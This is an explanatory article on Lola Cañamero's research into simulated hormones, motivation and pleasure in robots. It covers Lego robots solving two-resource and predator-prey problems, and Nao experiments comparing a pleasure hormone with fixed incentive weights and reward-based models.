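# Lola Cañamero's research on pleasure, reward and simulated hormones in robots

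## How can a simulated hormone change what a robot does?

Lola Cañamero is an artificial intelligence and robotics researcher who studies emotion and motivation by building robots with simulated bodily needs. Each robot has to keep internal quantities such as energy within limits. A robot that fails stops operating, or "dies" in her papers' terms. Many of the robots also have simulated hormones, which are numbers in the control program that rise after certain events, usually fade with time, and change how the robot perceives its surroundings or its own condition. She and her colleagues have used these hormones to model fear-like and anxiety-like behaviour and, in a 2016 study with Matthew Lewis, pleasure.

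Cañamero earned a first degree in philosophy in Madrid and a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of Paris-XI, then turned to robotics as a postdoctoral fellow with Rodney Brooks at MIT and Luc Steels in Brussels. She joined the University of Hertfordshire in 2001 and later headed its Embodied Emotion, Cognition and (Inter-)Action Lab. Since September 2020 she has held a chair in robotics and neuroscience at CY Cergy Paris University. In the lecture abstract *Affective Autonomous Robots and Interdisciplinary Research on Emotion*, Cañamero (2021) gives two reasons for modelling emotions in robots. It can help explain what emotions do, in a way that covers both animals and machines, and it can produce robots that adapt better to their surroundings.

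There is also a methodological reason, which Cañamero (2019) sets out in *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research*. A theory of emotion can stay vague about mechanism on paper, but anyone who builds it into a robot has to pick a mechanism, and can then compare it with a different one in the same arena. Cañamero borrows Herbert Simon's distinction between models that predict a system's behaviour and models that embody a few of its key features and have to operate under the same laws. She places her robots in the second group, along with Simon's example of an artificial satellite, which is a moon rather than a simulation of one.

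### One robot and two resources

Cañamero's robots must decide what to do next when several needs compete, a problem called action selection. Its simplest form is the two-resource problem, in which one robot must alternate between two resources to satisfy two needs. Avila-García and Cañamero describe a version built from Lego in *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures* (2005), which appears in full in the AISB symposium volume *Agents that Want and Like* (2005). The arena is a walled square one metre on a side. Bright patches on the floor represent heat, and dark patches represent food.

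The robot has two homeostatic variables, temperature and energy, each with an ideal value of 100 and a lethal limit of 0. The program expresses the gap between the ideal and current values, called the deficit, as a number between 0 and 1. Every activity increases at least one deficit. Searching adds 0.2 to both, while warming up removes 1.0 from the temperature deficit and adds 0.3 to the energy deficit. If those amounts are points on the 100-point scale and apply at every step of the program, a robot that only warmed itself would use up a full store of energy in about 333 steps, or less than a minute and a half at 260 milliseconds per step.

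A deficit alone does not settle what the robot does. The program computes a motivation, the strength of an urge, from the deficit and from what the robot perceives:

m = d + (d × α × c)

Here d is the deficit, c is the strength of the perceived cue (how clearly the robot's sensor registers food, say) and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much cues count. Because the cue multiplies the deficit, food does not attract a robot with no energy deficit. α controls how strongly a perceived object attracts the robot to act on it, which psychologists call incentive salience.

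Suppose the temperature deficit is 0.6, the energy deficit is 0.4, and the robot is standing on food with no heat in range. With α at 1, the motivation to eat is 0.8 and the motivation to get warm is 0.6, so the robot eats. This is opportunism, which means using a resource whose deficit is not the largest. With α at 0.3, the motivation to eat drops to 0.52, and the robot drives on in search of heat, even though its needs, surroundings and program are the same. A simulated hormone can produce this change in behavior by adjusting α at the right time.

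### Gridland

Cañamero had started with a far more elaborate model. *Modeling Motivations and Emotions as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior* (Cañamero, 1997) presented a simulated creature living in a two-dimensional world called Gridland. The creature represented a "newborn", the first stage of a project that would follow an infant's cognitive development. Gridland contained resources, obstacles that could block access to them, friendly members of the creature's own kind, and enemies that could attack and kill it.

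Each agent had a simulated physiology of homeostatic variables and hormones. Some hormones excited or inhibited the whole system, while others acted only on particular receptors. Each agent also had a set of basic emotions, each with its own trigger and function. The functions followed the psychologist Nico Frijda's account of emotions as mechanisms that change or maintain an agent's relation to its environment. In his view, anger blocks outside influences, fear protects against them, and sadness halts an activity for which the agent is not prepared.

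An emotion normally helped the agent keep its variables in range, but it did harm when it was too intense or occurred in the wrong context. Excessive anger could make an agent bump into things and hurt itself. It could also disturb the neural network that recognised objects, leaving the agent "confused", so that it might interact with the wrong object.

In 2019, Cañamero identified two faults with the design. She had written the emotions in by hand and fixed their functions beforehand, so the model could not show how something emotion-like might emerge from simpler processes, or what the smallest sufficient set of mechanisms would be. The model also had so many interacting parts that it was hard to trace any behaviour to the mechanism behind it. If an angry agent survived longer, for example, it was hard to tell which hormones, receptors or triggers were responsible. Cañamero had already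 pointed to a remedy in *Designing Emotions for Activity Selection* (2000), where she argued for working from the bottom up, starting with what the environment, the task and the agent's architecture require of an emotional system and only then choosing the emotions.

### Two robots in one arena

Cañamero's work with Orlando Avila-García, then at Hertfordshire, simplified Gridland to the Lego arena and used one hormone at a time. A robot alone with static resources survived easily. In 2004 the pair added a second, identical robot, and each robot had its own two-resource problem to solve. The robots could not communicate or recognise each other as robots. Each detected the other only through its bump sensors, as it did a wall.

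The robots now died easily with the old program, and Cañamero names two main causes. First, a robot had to stand on a resource to consume it, which blocked the other robot from getting on. The second cause was excessive opportunism, in which a robot kept consuming the resource it needed less until it was too late to reach the one it needed more.

Avila-García and Cañamero could have programmed routines for fighting and fleeing. They left the program as it was and treated the trouble as one of attention, adding a hormone that acted on perception. Its release depended on how intense the robot's need was and on its "risk of death", a measure of how near its variables stood to their lethal limits. It had two effects:

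- When need was high and the risk of death was also high, the hormone reduced the salience of the resource the robot did not need. The robot often drove straight over the wrong patch without stopping.
- When need was high but the risk of death was low, the hormone cancelled the bump sensors. The robot no longer reversed on contact.

Sometimes a rival is parked on the patch the robot needs. If the robot's bump sensors are cancelled, it keeps driving and pushes the rival off. A robot closer to death still detects the bump, so it reverses and gives up the patch. To an onlooker this would look something like fight or flight, though the program contains no instruction for either.

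A bump sensor gives the same reading for a rival and for a wall, so when the hormone cancelled that reading, the robot stopped registering bumps from either. A robot stuck in a corner could keep ramming the wall until it died with its need unmet. Cañamero compares this to misdirected aggression in animals. Such a failure should be expected when a hormone works by deleting information, because the program cannot keep the part of the signal that is still useful.

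Cañamero writes in her retrospective that the hormone greatly improved survival, but she gives no figure, and the AISB paper refers readers to the 2004 paper for the quantitative analysis. These later accounts firmly support the claim that the hormone changed the kind of behaviour, but they don't establish how much it helped overall.

### The 2005 version

The AISB paper has a revised design with explicit equations. The robots gained a way of detecting each other, a signal s between 0 and 1, and the concentration of the hormone became the sum of this signal and the risk of death R:

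concentration = R + s

The hormone then has two functions. The first is to lower the weight on cues, α, which equals 1 − concentration but cannot fall below zero. (The printed formula has "min" where the prose requires "max", and two of the paper's other equations have "max" where a cap requires "min".) In the example above, a concentration of 0.7 lowers α to 0.3, so the robot passes the food. As danger grows, α approaches zero, cues stop influencing the robot, and it pursues its largest deficit. This differs slightly from the 2004 hormone, which dulled only the resource the robot did not need, because here both resources lose their pull.

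Under the other function, the hormone now cancels the bump sensors only at concentrations between 1 and 2. If R, like s, runs from 0 to 1, risk alone cannot push the concentration past 1, so the robot should still detect walls when no rival is in front of it. A concentration near 2 would then mean that a rival is present and the robot is close to death, and the sensors have to keep working at that level so that it stays out of fights.

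Avila-García and Cañamero ran this version 16 times, for about five minutes each. They report that the robot recovered stable cycles of activity and showed a sequence of behaviour that nobody had programmed. When a robot consuming a resource detected its competitor approaching, it would stop, leave the patch and drive straight at the other robot. On contact, it pushed if it was in no danger and turned away otherwise. Avila-García and Cañamero write that an external observer could interpret this behaviour as "fear", "aggression" or protection of resources.

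### A prey robot that registers damage early

The program recalculated the competitors' hormone from present conditions, so the rival's contribution vanished as soon as the rival went out of range. This was inadequate for the next problem, in which Avila-García and Cañamero turned one robot into a predator that chased and rammed the other. They gave the prey a third homeostatic variable, integrity, which fell whenever the predator touched the wire ring around the prey's body. The prey could restore it only in a "nest" in one corner.

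The old architecture did badly. According to Cañamero's description of the 2007 paper on this scenario, the two robots moved at the same speed, so a prey under attack could rarely escape for long enough to heal or feed. Even when the prey was made faster, the predator kept damaging it and interrupting its feeding. The prey had to react before it was hit. The AISB paper explains that a simple alarm on sight of the predator would not work, because the relevant sensor pointed forwards and the predator seldom passed in front of it.

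The solution was a slowly decaying hormone, released by a simulated gland in proportion to the predator signal. The gland was adapted from an artificial endocrine system by Mark Neal and Jon Timmis. At each step, the program kept 98% of the existing hormone and added what the gland had just released, up to a maximum of 100. Without further release, half of the hormone remains after about 34 steps, or nine seconds, and a tenth after half a minute.

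The hormone changed how the robot perceived its own body. The program added 0.005 times the concentration to the integrity deficit before computing the motivation to heal, so at full concentration an undamaged robot perceived an integrity deficit of 0.5. An undamaged prey robot with an energy deficit of 0.4, no temperature deficit and no cue in range would ordinarily look for food. After a close encounter with the predator, it heads for the nest instead, although nothing has touched it and the predator may be out of sight.

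In 16 runs of 1,600 steps, nearly two hours in total, the prey with the hormone was more stable and kept its variables in range better than the prey without it. It spent significantly more time seeking the nest and recovering in it, and it interrupted feeding and warming more often. Avila-García and Cañamero compare this to apprehension, the biological term for animals paying less attention to foraging when predators may be nearby. Cañamero later described the system as a simple model of phenomena underlying the anticipatory role of anxiety.

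A robot that leaves a meal early gets less food, and whether leaving helps depends on the danger. The authors set the release and decay rates by trial and error before the experiments, so their result shows that a hormone with well-chosen rates helps this robot in this arena. In *Emotions, Motivation-Based Action Selection and Dynamic Environments*, a doctoral thesis that Cañamero co-supervised, O'Bryne (2013) varied the amount of hormone released and the distance at which prey and predator could sense each other. The architecture's performance changed with the robot's body and environment as well as with its program. The most fearful prey does not always do best, and O'Bryne cites a species of lizard that lets predators come closer while it is eating.

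### Why "hormonal"

Cañamero compares these robots to the neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous's theory of emotion. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, and they can make one anatomical circuit perform different functions. Fellous holds that emotions are patterns of this modulation rather than the output of special emotion centres in the brain. In his view, cognition is the processing of information in brain structures, and emotion is the state of modulation of those same structures. Modulation can last far longer than neural activity, which takes milliseconds, and this helps explain why an emotion can outlast the event that triggered it. He argues that emotions mainly serve to spread "simplified but high impact information" through many levels of the system at once.

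Fellous therefore advised roboticists not to build emotion as a separate module that computes a value, not to make it depend entirely on cognitive evaluation, and to give it a time course of its own. Gridland's purpose-built emotions don't fit the first recommendation well. Cañamero thinks the Lego robots satisfy all three. The prey fits very well, since its hormone is a single number that outlasts the sighting and shifts the balance among all its needs. The 2005 competitors fit the third recommendation less well, because their hormone has no time course apart from the events that produce it.

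Cañamero prefers the term "hormonal modulation" to Fellous's "neuromodulation", partly because the line between hormones, neurohormones and neuromodulators is less sharp than textbooks once suggested. She also thinks emotion involves the whole body as it interacts with the physical and social world, not only the brain. The hormone in the Lego robots is only a variable in a program, but what it did for them depended on their bodies, which had a bump sensor that gave the same reading for walls and rivals and an infrared sensor that pointed only forwards.

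## How does pleasure in these robots differ from reward?

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores the outcome of an action. The learning program uses the score to make some actions more likely in future and others less likely. Most robot models of pleasure, including one that Cañamero worked on, have treated pleasure as this kind of reward. The pleasure hormone in her 2016 study with Lewis instead changes what the robot does over the next few seconds and then fades, and the robot learns nothing from it.

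### Pleasure as reward

In *Hedonic Value* (2013), Cos, Cañamero and colleagues described a simulated agent with three drives: hunger, fatigue and curiosity. Each drive grows as a homeostatic variable moves away from its ideal value. The agent wanders until it meets an object, then eats, rests or interacts with the object. An action reduces a drive only if the object permits that action, so the agent must learn which action to choose for each combination of needs and objects.

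The agent learns with an actor-critic algorithm. The actor scores the three behaviours, and the agent carries out the top-scoring one 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the present state. After each behaviour, the program compares the reward with the critic's estimate and uses the difference to correct both the actor and the critic. This agent also has a simulated hormone, but it only turns learning on and off. A sudden change in a homeostatic variable releases the hormone, and learning continues until the hormone has faded.

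Many learning programs give a fixed reward for reaching a goal. Cos and colleagues instead made the reward depend on the agent's condition and surroundings, and they call the result "hedonic value":

r = [1 / (1 + λ)] × [(d₁ − d₂) · u] / |d₂|

Here d₁ and d₂ are the agent's three drives before and after the behaviour, and u is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the ideal state towards the agent's present state. (d₁ − d₂) · u is therefore the agent's progress towards the ideal. The program divides this progress by |d₂|, the remaining deficit, and scales it by a factor that depends on λ, which represents how often the agent meets objects.

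At any one moment, this formula gives the largest reward for reducing the most pressing need. Suppose that hunger is 0.8, fatigue is 0.2, curiosity is 0, and either eating or resting would lower its drive by 0.1. Ignoring λ, the reward is about 0.13 for eating and 0.015 for resting. However, the same improvement brings a larger reward as the agent approaches its ideal state. If hunger is the only drive, the reward is 0.125 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.5 for a fall from 0.3 to 0.2. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening observation that a meal gives most pleasure on an empty stomach.

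Cos and colleagues describe the effect of scarcity on reward in three inconsistent ways, and it's unclear which one produced the results. They tested the agent in three environments, with λ at 0.9 where objects were most frequent (the "ideal" case), 0.3 where they were fairly abundant and 0.1 where they were scarce. The formula gives scaling factors of about 0.53, 0.77 and 0.91, so scarcity raises the reward by a factor of 1.7 at most. In the text, however, they say the reward is halved in the ideal environment, tripled in the abundant one and multiplied by ten in the scarce one, which is a twentyfold range. Then in the discussion they say that longer gaps between successful encounters make the reward smaller, which is the opposite of both.

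The team ran 20 simulations per condition and measured how many behaviours the agent needed to get from a random state of deficit to a satisfied one. After learning, the average was 11 in the ideal environment, 18 in the abundant one and 26 in the scarce one. The agent's choices matched a simple rule of always serving the largest drive 72% of the time in the ideal environment and 65% of the time in the abundant one. In the scarce environment, its choices shifted from need-driven to stimulus-driven, and it mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed.

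Cos and colleagues conclude that a reward tied to the agent's own condition helps it adapt faster. Their main evidence is that learning took about as long in the scarce environment as in the abundant one, which they attribute to the larger reward for each rare encounter. But they didn't test an agent with a fixed reward, and discuss one only in theory, as a "compulsive glutton" that keeps eating because its reward never drops. Their formula may also be unnecessary to explain the shift to stimulus-driven choice. Each object in the scarce environment permitted only one behaviour, so an agent with almost any sensible reward would probably have learned to do whatever the object it met allowed.

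### Why Lewis and Cañamero set reward aside

In *Hedonic quality or reward*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) cite this model as their group's earlier work on pleasure as reward, but they no longer assume that pleasure has to work through learning or signal that something is useful to the body.

Lewis and Cañamero draw partly on Frijda, the psychologist whose account of emotion had shaped Gridland. Frijda wrote of "pleasures" in the plural. People enjoy tastes, achievement, relief, company, activity and beauty, and several of these have no plain link to a bodily need. If a model defines pleasure as progress towards the ideal state, it excludes such pleasures, and researchers can't use it to test whether they benefit an agent. Lewis and Cañamero therefore adopt the broad, everyday sense of pleasure as "liking". They also suspect that pleasure evolved early and is closely tied to sensation, so they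 look for its effects in perception before turning to learning or memory.

In neuroscience, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "liking" from "wanting". Dayan (2022) summarises the difference in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*. Liking is the hedonic value of a thing such as a food, and researchers usually assess it in animals from facial reactions to tastes. Wanting is the power of a thing to draw behaviour towards it. Opioids modulate liking, while wanting depends on dopamine. In addiction, a person can strongly want a drug that no longer gives much enjoyment.

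Berridge and Robinson at first shared the dominant view of the 1980s, that dopamine produces pleasure, as they recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. On that view, addicts whose brains had been sensitised by repeated drug use should get more pleasure from each dose and might then take less of the drug for the same enjoyment, but nobody thought this described addiction. Experiments on animals' reactions to tastes began to change Berridge and Robinson's minds.

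In Edmund Rolls's theory, which *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) sets out, the brain doesn't need two systems, because the same gene-specified reward motivates an animal to seek a goal and produces the emotion when the animal gets it. Rolls argues that this is more efficient for evolution, since genes have to specify each goal only once.

Lewis and Cañamero are interested in how an agent gets from liking something to wanting it. The usual explanation is learning, in which the agent enjoys a food, the enjoyment acts as a reward, and the agent seeks that food next time. Their robot makes the link more directly. Consuming something releases a hormone that immediately strengthens the pull of whatever relevant objects the robot can see.

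### The pleasure hormone, step by step

The robot is a Nao, a small commercial humanoid, and it faces a two-resource problem. Its homeostatic variables are energy, which it restores by "eating" from red balls, and hydration, which it restores by "drinking" from green ones. Each variable has a deficit from 0 to 100, and the robot dies if either deficit reaches 100. Both deficits grow by 0.1 every quarter of a second, so a robot that starts with both at 20 and finds no food or drink lasts three minutes and 20 seconds. A bite or a drink lowers the matching deficit by 10, which offsets 25 seconds of growth.

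The program computes motivation with the Lego robots' formula, deficit + (deficit × α × cue). The cue is proportional to the apparent size of the largest matching ball in the camera's view, or zero if none is visible. The weight α is now 0.01 times the hormone level, so more hormone gives visible objects more incentive salience.

The amount of hormone released depends on how abruptly a deficit shrinks. Every half second, the program calculates how fast each deficit is changing and how much that rate has changed since the last check, which gives the deficit's second derivative. If the second derivative is negative, the program multiplies its size by 0.4 and adds the result to the hormone level. A bite that removes 10 units of deficit gives a second derivative of about −40, so it releases 16 units of hormone.

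This makes the hormone a response to a change for the better. If food trickled into the robot at a steady rate, only the start of the meal would release any. The end of each bite registers as a change for the worse, which Lewis and Cañamero would count as displeasure, but they left displeasure out to keep the model simple. The release also doesn't depend on how hungry the robot is. A full-sized bite releases 16 units whether the deficit is 80 or 20, whereas in the 2013 formula the value of everything depends on the remaining deficit.

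The hormone then decays towards a background level of 10. Once a second, the program removes 19% of the amount above that level, which gives a half-life of 3.3 seconds. Lewis and Cañamero chose these values by trial so that the hormone would last long enough to affect behaviour, but would not still affect it long after the meal.

Suppose the robot has a hunger deficit of 40 and a thirst deficit of 50. It can see food but no drink, and the food cue has an illustrative value of 1. For simplicity, the deficits stay fixed.

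| Moment | Hormone | α | Hunger score | Thirst score | Stronger motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background level | 10 | 0.10 | 44.0 | 50 | Thirst |
| Just after one bite | 26 | 0.26 | 50.4 | 50 | Hunger |
| 3.3 seconds later | 18 | 0.18 | 47.2 | 50 | Thirst |

At the background level, the robot would leave the food to look for drink. Just after a bite, it stays.

A real bite also lowers hunger by 10. If the robot took this bite at a deficit of 40, hunger would drop to 30 and score only 37.8, so thirst would score higher despite the hormone. The middle row better describes a robot whose hunger and thirst deficits were both 50 before it ate. Without the extra hormone, that robot would leave after one bite. The hormone keeps hunger's score slightly above thirst's, but only until the next decay step, up to a second later, when hunger's score falls to 49.2. The robot therefore has to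 take another bite quickly. Bites in quick succession raise the hormone level further, since each adds 16 units before the previous 16 have decayed.

The hormone thus produces persistence, meaning that the robot continues with a resource after the deficit it reduces is no longer the largest. It has much less effect on opportunism, because it is high only during and just after consumption, when the resource in front of the robot is usually the one it is already consuming. Both motivations share the same α, so hormone from eating would also make a visible drink more attractive, but the level has mostly returned to background by the time the robot reaches another resource.

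The Nao does not learn from pleasure. After eating from a red ball a hundred times, it still approaches the next one by the same rules, and about ten seconds after a bite only an eighth of the extra hormone remains. The 2013 agent stores the effect of each reward in its actor and critic, so it behaves differently when it next meets a similar situation.

The design also links liking to wanting more closely than Berridge and Robinson's theory does. Because α is always a hundredth of the hormone level, any release of the hormone immediately makes visible resources more attractive, as long as the robot has some need for them.

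### Three kinds of pleasure

Lewis and Cañamero describe this release as pleasure from satisfying needs. They compare it with two other arrangements, which they count as pleasure unrelated to need.

One candidate for pleasure is a fixed weight, α, of 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6, which nothing the robot does can alter. Cañamero's group suggests thinking of it as a background hormone level that events do not affect, the result of a drug, or a pathological condition. The lowest value, 0.1, matches the background level of the robot with the changing hormone. A fixed α is the least obvious candidate, because it is the same whether the robot is eating, searching or close to death.

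The other is an extra release of hormone from the act of consuming, which they call hedonic quality. Each time the robot consumes the chosen resource, whether food or drink, the program adds 40 units of hormone, regardless of the resource's effect on the robot's deficits. They compare this to food "tasting good". In the experiment that used this extra release, they reduced each bite to 7 units of nutrition and doubled the multiplier for need-related release to 0.8. By their formula, a bite then releases 22.4 units through need satisfaction (the paper prints 21.6), so the extra 40 makes up nearly two-thirds of the total.

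Lewis and Cañamero acknowledge that they could have got the same total release without a separate mechanism for taste. Since every bite was equally nutritious, they could have raised the multiplier on need-related release for one resource from 0.8 to about 2.2. The two methods would give different totals only if nutrition varied. If a bite were half as nutritious, the total under the higher multiplier would fall by half, from 62.4 units to 31.2. With the separate release for taste, the total would fall only to 51.2, and the robot would persist longer with the poorer food.

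This could help when only poor food is available. It also means that a ball with no nutrition would still release 40 units at every bite, which Lewis and Cañamero name as a drawback of the design. They also see a use for the separation in animals and more complex robots, where digestion takes time. Taste could then give pleasure at once, and nutrition could give it later.

### Later models

Most later models use reward again. The main line of work is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) traces its starting point to Clark Hull's 1943 theory that animals learn whatever reduces their drives, and lists Cañamero's 1997 model among early uses of such ideas outside reinforcement learning.

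Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in standard reinforcement learning the designer decides what counts as a reward. The homeostatic version derives reward from the agent's body. The program combines all the deficits into one number, the drive, which measures the agent's distance from its ideal state. Reward is the drive before an event minus the drive after it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the same definition but multiplies the difference by a constant.

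In the simplest case, the drive is the straight-line distance between the agent's current state and its ideal. With a hunger deficit of 40 and a thirst deficit of 50, the drive is about 64.0. Ten units of food reduce it to 58.3, for a reward of 5.7, and ten units of drink reduce it to 56.6, for a reward of 7.5. If the agent were already at its ideal, the same food would push it past that point and earn a negative reward. In the Nao, the food would release the same 16 units of hormone in both cases.

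With this definition, an agent that maximises reward also minimises its total deviation from the ideal, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. This guarantee is stronger than any in the 2013 or 2016 models, but the definition has no obvious role for pleasure unrelated to need. When Yoshida and colleagues discuss taste, they describe an extension in which a food's taste is an unbiased predictor of its effect on the body. Lewis and Cañamero chose not to assume that good taste predicts usefulness.

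Dayan explains why an animal might need such a forecast. Digestion is slow, so by the time the gut has registered a meal's worth, it is hard to know which action led to it. He proposes that liking is an early estimate of that worth, which the brain can later cancel. In the mathematical technique he uses, called potential-based shaping, tasting sweet food adds a provisional amount to the learning signal, and the same amount is subtracted after digestion. If the food was nourishing, the real reward makes up for the subtraction, but if it was sweet with no nutritional value, adding 2 on tasting and subtracting 2 later leaves no net effect. Lewis and Cañamero's extra release has no such correction, so a sweet but useless food would keep holding the robot's attention for as long as the robot's need lasted.

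Maroto-Gómez, Burguete-Alventosa and colleagues (2024), in *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, borrow directly from the 2016 study in their model for Mini, a companion robot for older adults. They add a pleasure term to a simulated dopamine level that also depends on learned predictions of reward. This term grows with how far a deficit falls, the size of the deficit, and a weight for individual preference. They call it a "reward update", but in their printed equations the learning rule uses only the reward prediction error. The program adds pleasure afterwards, when it calculates how strongly the robot is motivated, so pleasure still acts directly on motivation, much as it does in the Nao.

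Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, include hedonic quality in the reward. Their simulated agent moves around a grid with four charging stations, each with a fixed pleasure value from 1 to 4 that is unrelated to how much energy it supplies. One version of the agent learns from a reward based only on how close its energy is to the ideal, while the other's reward also includes the station's pleasure value.

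When all the stations supplied the same energy, the agent with a slow metabolism spent most of its training at the most pleasurable station, and in tests its energy was usually below the ideal. Without the pleasure values, its energy had stayed close to the ideal. The agent with a fast metabolism went to the nearest station whatever its pleasure value, because it used energy too quickly to travel farther. Berto and colleagues conclude that the slow agent preferred pleasure to keeping its energy balanced. But its average reward fell during training, so poor learning may explain some of the result. When the stations supplied different amounts of energy, the slow agent learned to balance pleasure and energy.

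Berto's program adds pleasure to the reward, so the agent can pursue pleasure for its own sake. Even when fully charged, it gains reward from visiting a pleasurable station. By contrast, no matter how much hormone its last bite released, a Nao has no motivation to eat when it is fully fed.

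## Does pleasure unrelated to need help a robot survive?

Lewis and Cañamero conclude from three experiments with the Nao robot that pleasure unrelated to need can help a robot survive. Their most direct evidence comes from an arena where drink was scarce. The robot died in four out of ten runs with the ordinary pleasure hormone, but in only one when drinking also released extra hormone for "taste". However, everything that gave the robot pleasure also fed it, and the difference in deaths is small for so few runs.

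### The arena and the measures

The arena was two metres square, with wooden walls 40 cm high. The red food balls and green drink balls sat on top of the walls, in view of the Nao's camera, and never ran out. Each condition had ten runs, and a run lasted six minutes, or less if the robot died. Each deficit grew by 144 points in six minutes, so a robot that started with both deficits at 20 would need at least seven bites of food and seven of drink to survive the whole run.

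Lewis and Cañamero measured persistence (carrying on with a resource after the other deficit has become the larger one) and opportunism (turning to a resource whose deficit is already the smaller one). Both measures include time spent looking for a ball and walking to it. Both deficits grow during that time, so a robot that sets off for a drink and never reaches it ends up worse off.

To measure how well the robot kept its deficits down, the group had previously used their ordinary (arithmetic) mean. This can mislead. A robot with a hunger deficit of 100 and a thirst deficit of 0 is dead, but its mean deficit is only 50, which looks better than a living robot with both deficits at 60. Lewis and Cañamero therefore prefer a measure based on the geometric mean:

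geometric discomfort = 100 − √[(100 − hunger) × (100 − thirst)]

The dead robot now scores 100, because one of its two factors is zero, and the living robot scores 60. The two measures agree when the deficits are equal; otherwise, geometric discomfort is higher and lies closer to the larger deficit. All discomfort figures below are geometric.

### When food and drink are easy to reach

The first experiment had four balls of each kind, all easy to see, and the robot started in the middle. Lewis and Cañamero compared the changing hormone with three fixed values of α, the weight that sets how strongly visible objects attract the robot. The second experiment used the same four settings in a harder arena.

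| Setting | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, divided arena | Deaths in ten runs, divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed α (0.1) | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Medium fixed α (0.35) | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| High fixed α (0.6) | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Changing hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

No robots died in the easy arena, and discomfort was lower at higher fixed values of α. Lewis and Cañamero add in a footnote that the robot still seemed to manage well in informal tests with much higher values.

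The motivation formula may explain why. Suppose both deficits are at 60 when the robot reaches a food ball, no drink is in view, and the food cue has an illustrative value of 1. Ignoring the slow growth of the deficits, a robot with α at 0.1 leaves after one bite, because its hunger deficit has dropped to 50 and hunger now scores 50 × 1.1 = 55, while thirst scores 60. With α at 0.35 it takes two bites, and with α at 0.6 it takes three, so the robot with the highest α gets three times as much food from the same walk as the one with the lowest.

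The robot with the changing hormone takes two bites in this example, as long as the second comes within about two seconds of the first, so it is as persistent as the robot with the medium α. But suppose it has not eaten recently and passes a food ball while looking for drink, with hunger at 50 and thirst at 60. The hormone is at its background level, so α is 0.1, hunger scores 55, and the robot keeps looking for drink. With α fixed at 0.35, hunger would score 67.5 and the robot would stop to eat.

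Lewis and Cañamero found that the robot with the hormone was about as opportunistic as the one with low α and about as persistent as the one with medium α. No fixed α they tried gave this combination, since raising a fixed α tends to raise both opportunism and persistence. With the hormone, a designer can set opportunism through the background level and persistence through the amount released and how fast it fades. The combination is the study's best-supported result, because it follows from the mechanism and appeared in both arenas.

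### When food and drink are far apart

In the second experiment, a cardboard box stood in the middle of the arena, with all the food in one area and all the drink in another. The robot often had to wander before it could see what it needed.

With the low α, the robot died in nine runs out of ten because it left each ball too soon. A bite offsets only 25 seconds of growth in one deficit, so if the robot takes one bite per visit, that deficit grows overall whenever it takes more than 25 seconds to return.

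The medium α was the safest setting, with two deaths. The high α had four deaths but the lowest discomfort, even though Lewis and Cañamero scored a dead robot at 100 for the rest of the six minutes. This happened because discomfort depends on both deficits, while death depends only on the larger one. For example, a robot with one deficit at 75 and the other at 10 has a discomfort of 52.6, while a robot with both at 55 has a discomfort of 55. But the first robot will die in about 62 seconds if it can't reduce its larger deficit, while the second has about 112 seconds.

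A high α makes a robot's two deficits more unequal, because a robot that is persistent or opportunistic reduces the smaller deficit while the larger one grows. The variance between the deficits was 44.9 with the low α and 192.4 with the high α, which corresponds to a gap about twice as wide. Lewis and Cañamero describe this as a kind of risk-taking. It did no harm in the easy arena, where the other resource was always close by.

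With the changing hormone, the robot died in five runs, more than with the medium or high α, and its discomfort was nearer to that of the low setting. Lewis and Cañamero note that they had not optimised the hormone's settings, and that a tuned version might do better. This is a fair objection to concluding that a changing hormone is worse than a fixed weight. But they had not searched for the best fixed α either, and they did not test a tuned hormone, so its advantage for survival in this arena remains a prediction.

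### When one resource gives extra pleasure

The third experiment was the only one to include hedonic quality, the extra release of hormone from the act of consuming. Lewis and Cañamero made drink scarce by putting out six food balls and two drink balls, again with a box in the middle. They expected that a robot getting equal pleasure from both might eat too much of the plentiful food and neglect the drink, so they tried releasing an extra 40 units of hormone with every drink, or with every bite of food. For comparison, they ran the robot with four balls of each kind, with and without extra pleasure from drink.

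| Resources | Extra pleasure from | Deaths in ten runs | Discomfort | Variance between deficits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Neither | 0 | 47.4 | 61.8 |
| Equal | Drink | 0 | 43.4 | 81.5 |
| Drink scarce | Neither | 4 (2 thirst, 2 hunger) | 57.6 | 76.2 |
| Drink scarce | Drink | 1 (hunger) | 50.1 | 98.0 |
| Drink scarce | Food | 3 (2 thirst, 1 hunger) | 52.2 | 105.5 |

Extra pleasure from drink worked roughly as intended. The robot kept drinking for longer after thirst had stopped being its largest deficit, so it began each search for the next drink with a smaller, safer thirst deficit. If the search takes two minutes, thirst rises by 48 points. A robot that stops drinking at a deficit of 40 will then reach 88 before it drinks again, while one that stops at 20 will reach 68.

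In an idealised cycle, both robots could search for the same time and consume the same amounts. Lewis and Cañamero point out that an observer would then see no difference between them, because they differ only in how close their deficits come to the limit. Real runs were much less regular because the time the robot took to find a drink varied widely.

They did not expect extra pleasure from the plentiful food to reduce discomfort, but it did, from 57.6 to 52.2. Their explanation is that a robot that eats more than usual has very low hunger when it next starts drinking, so thirst remains the larger deficit for longer and the robot drinks more too. In this experiment, each bite or drink removed 7 points of hunger or thirst. If thirst is 80, the robot needs five drinks to bring it below a hunger of 50, but nine to bring it below a hunger of 20.

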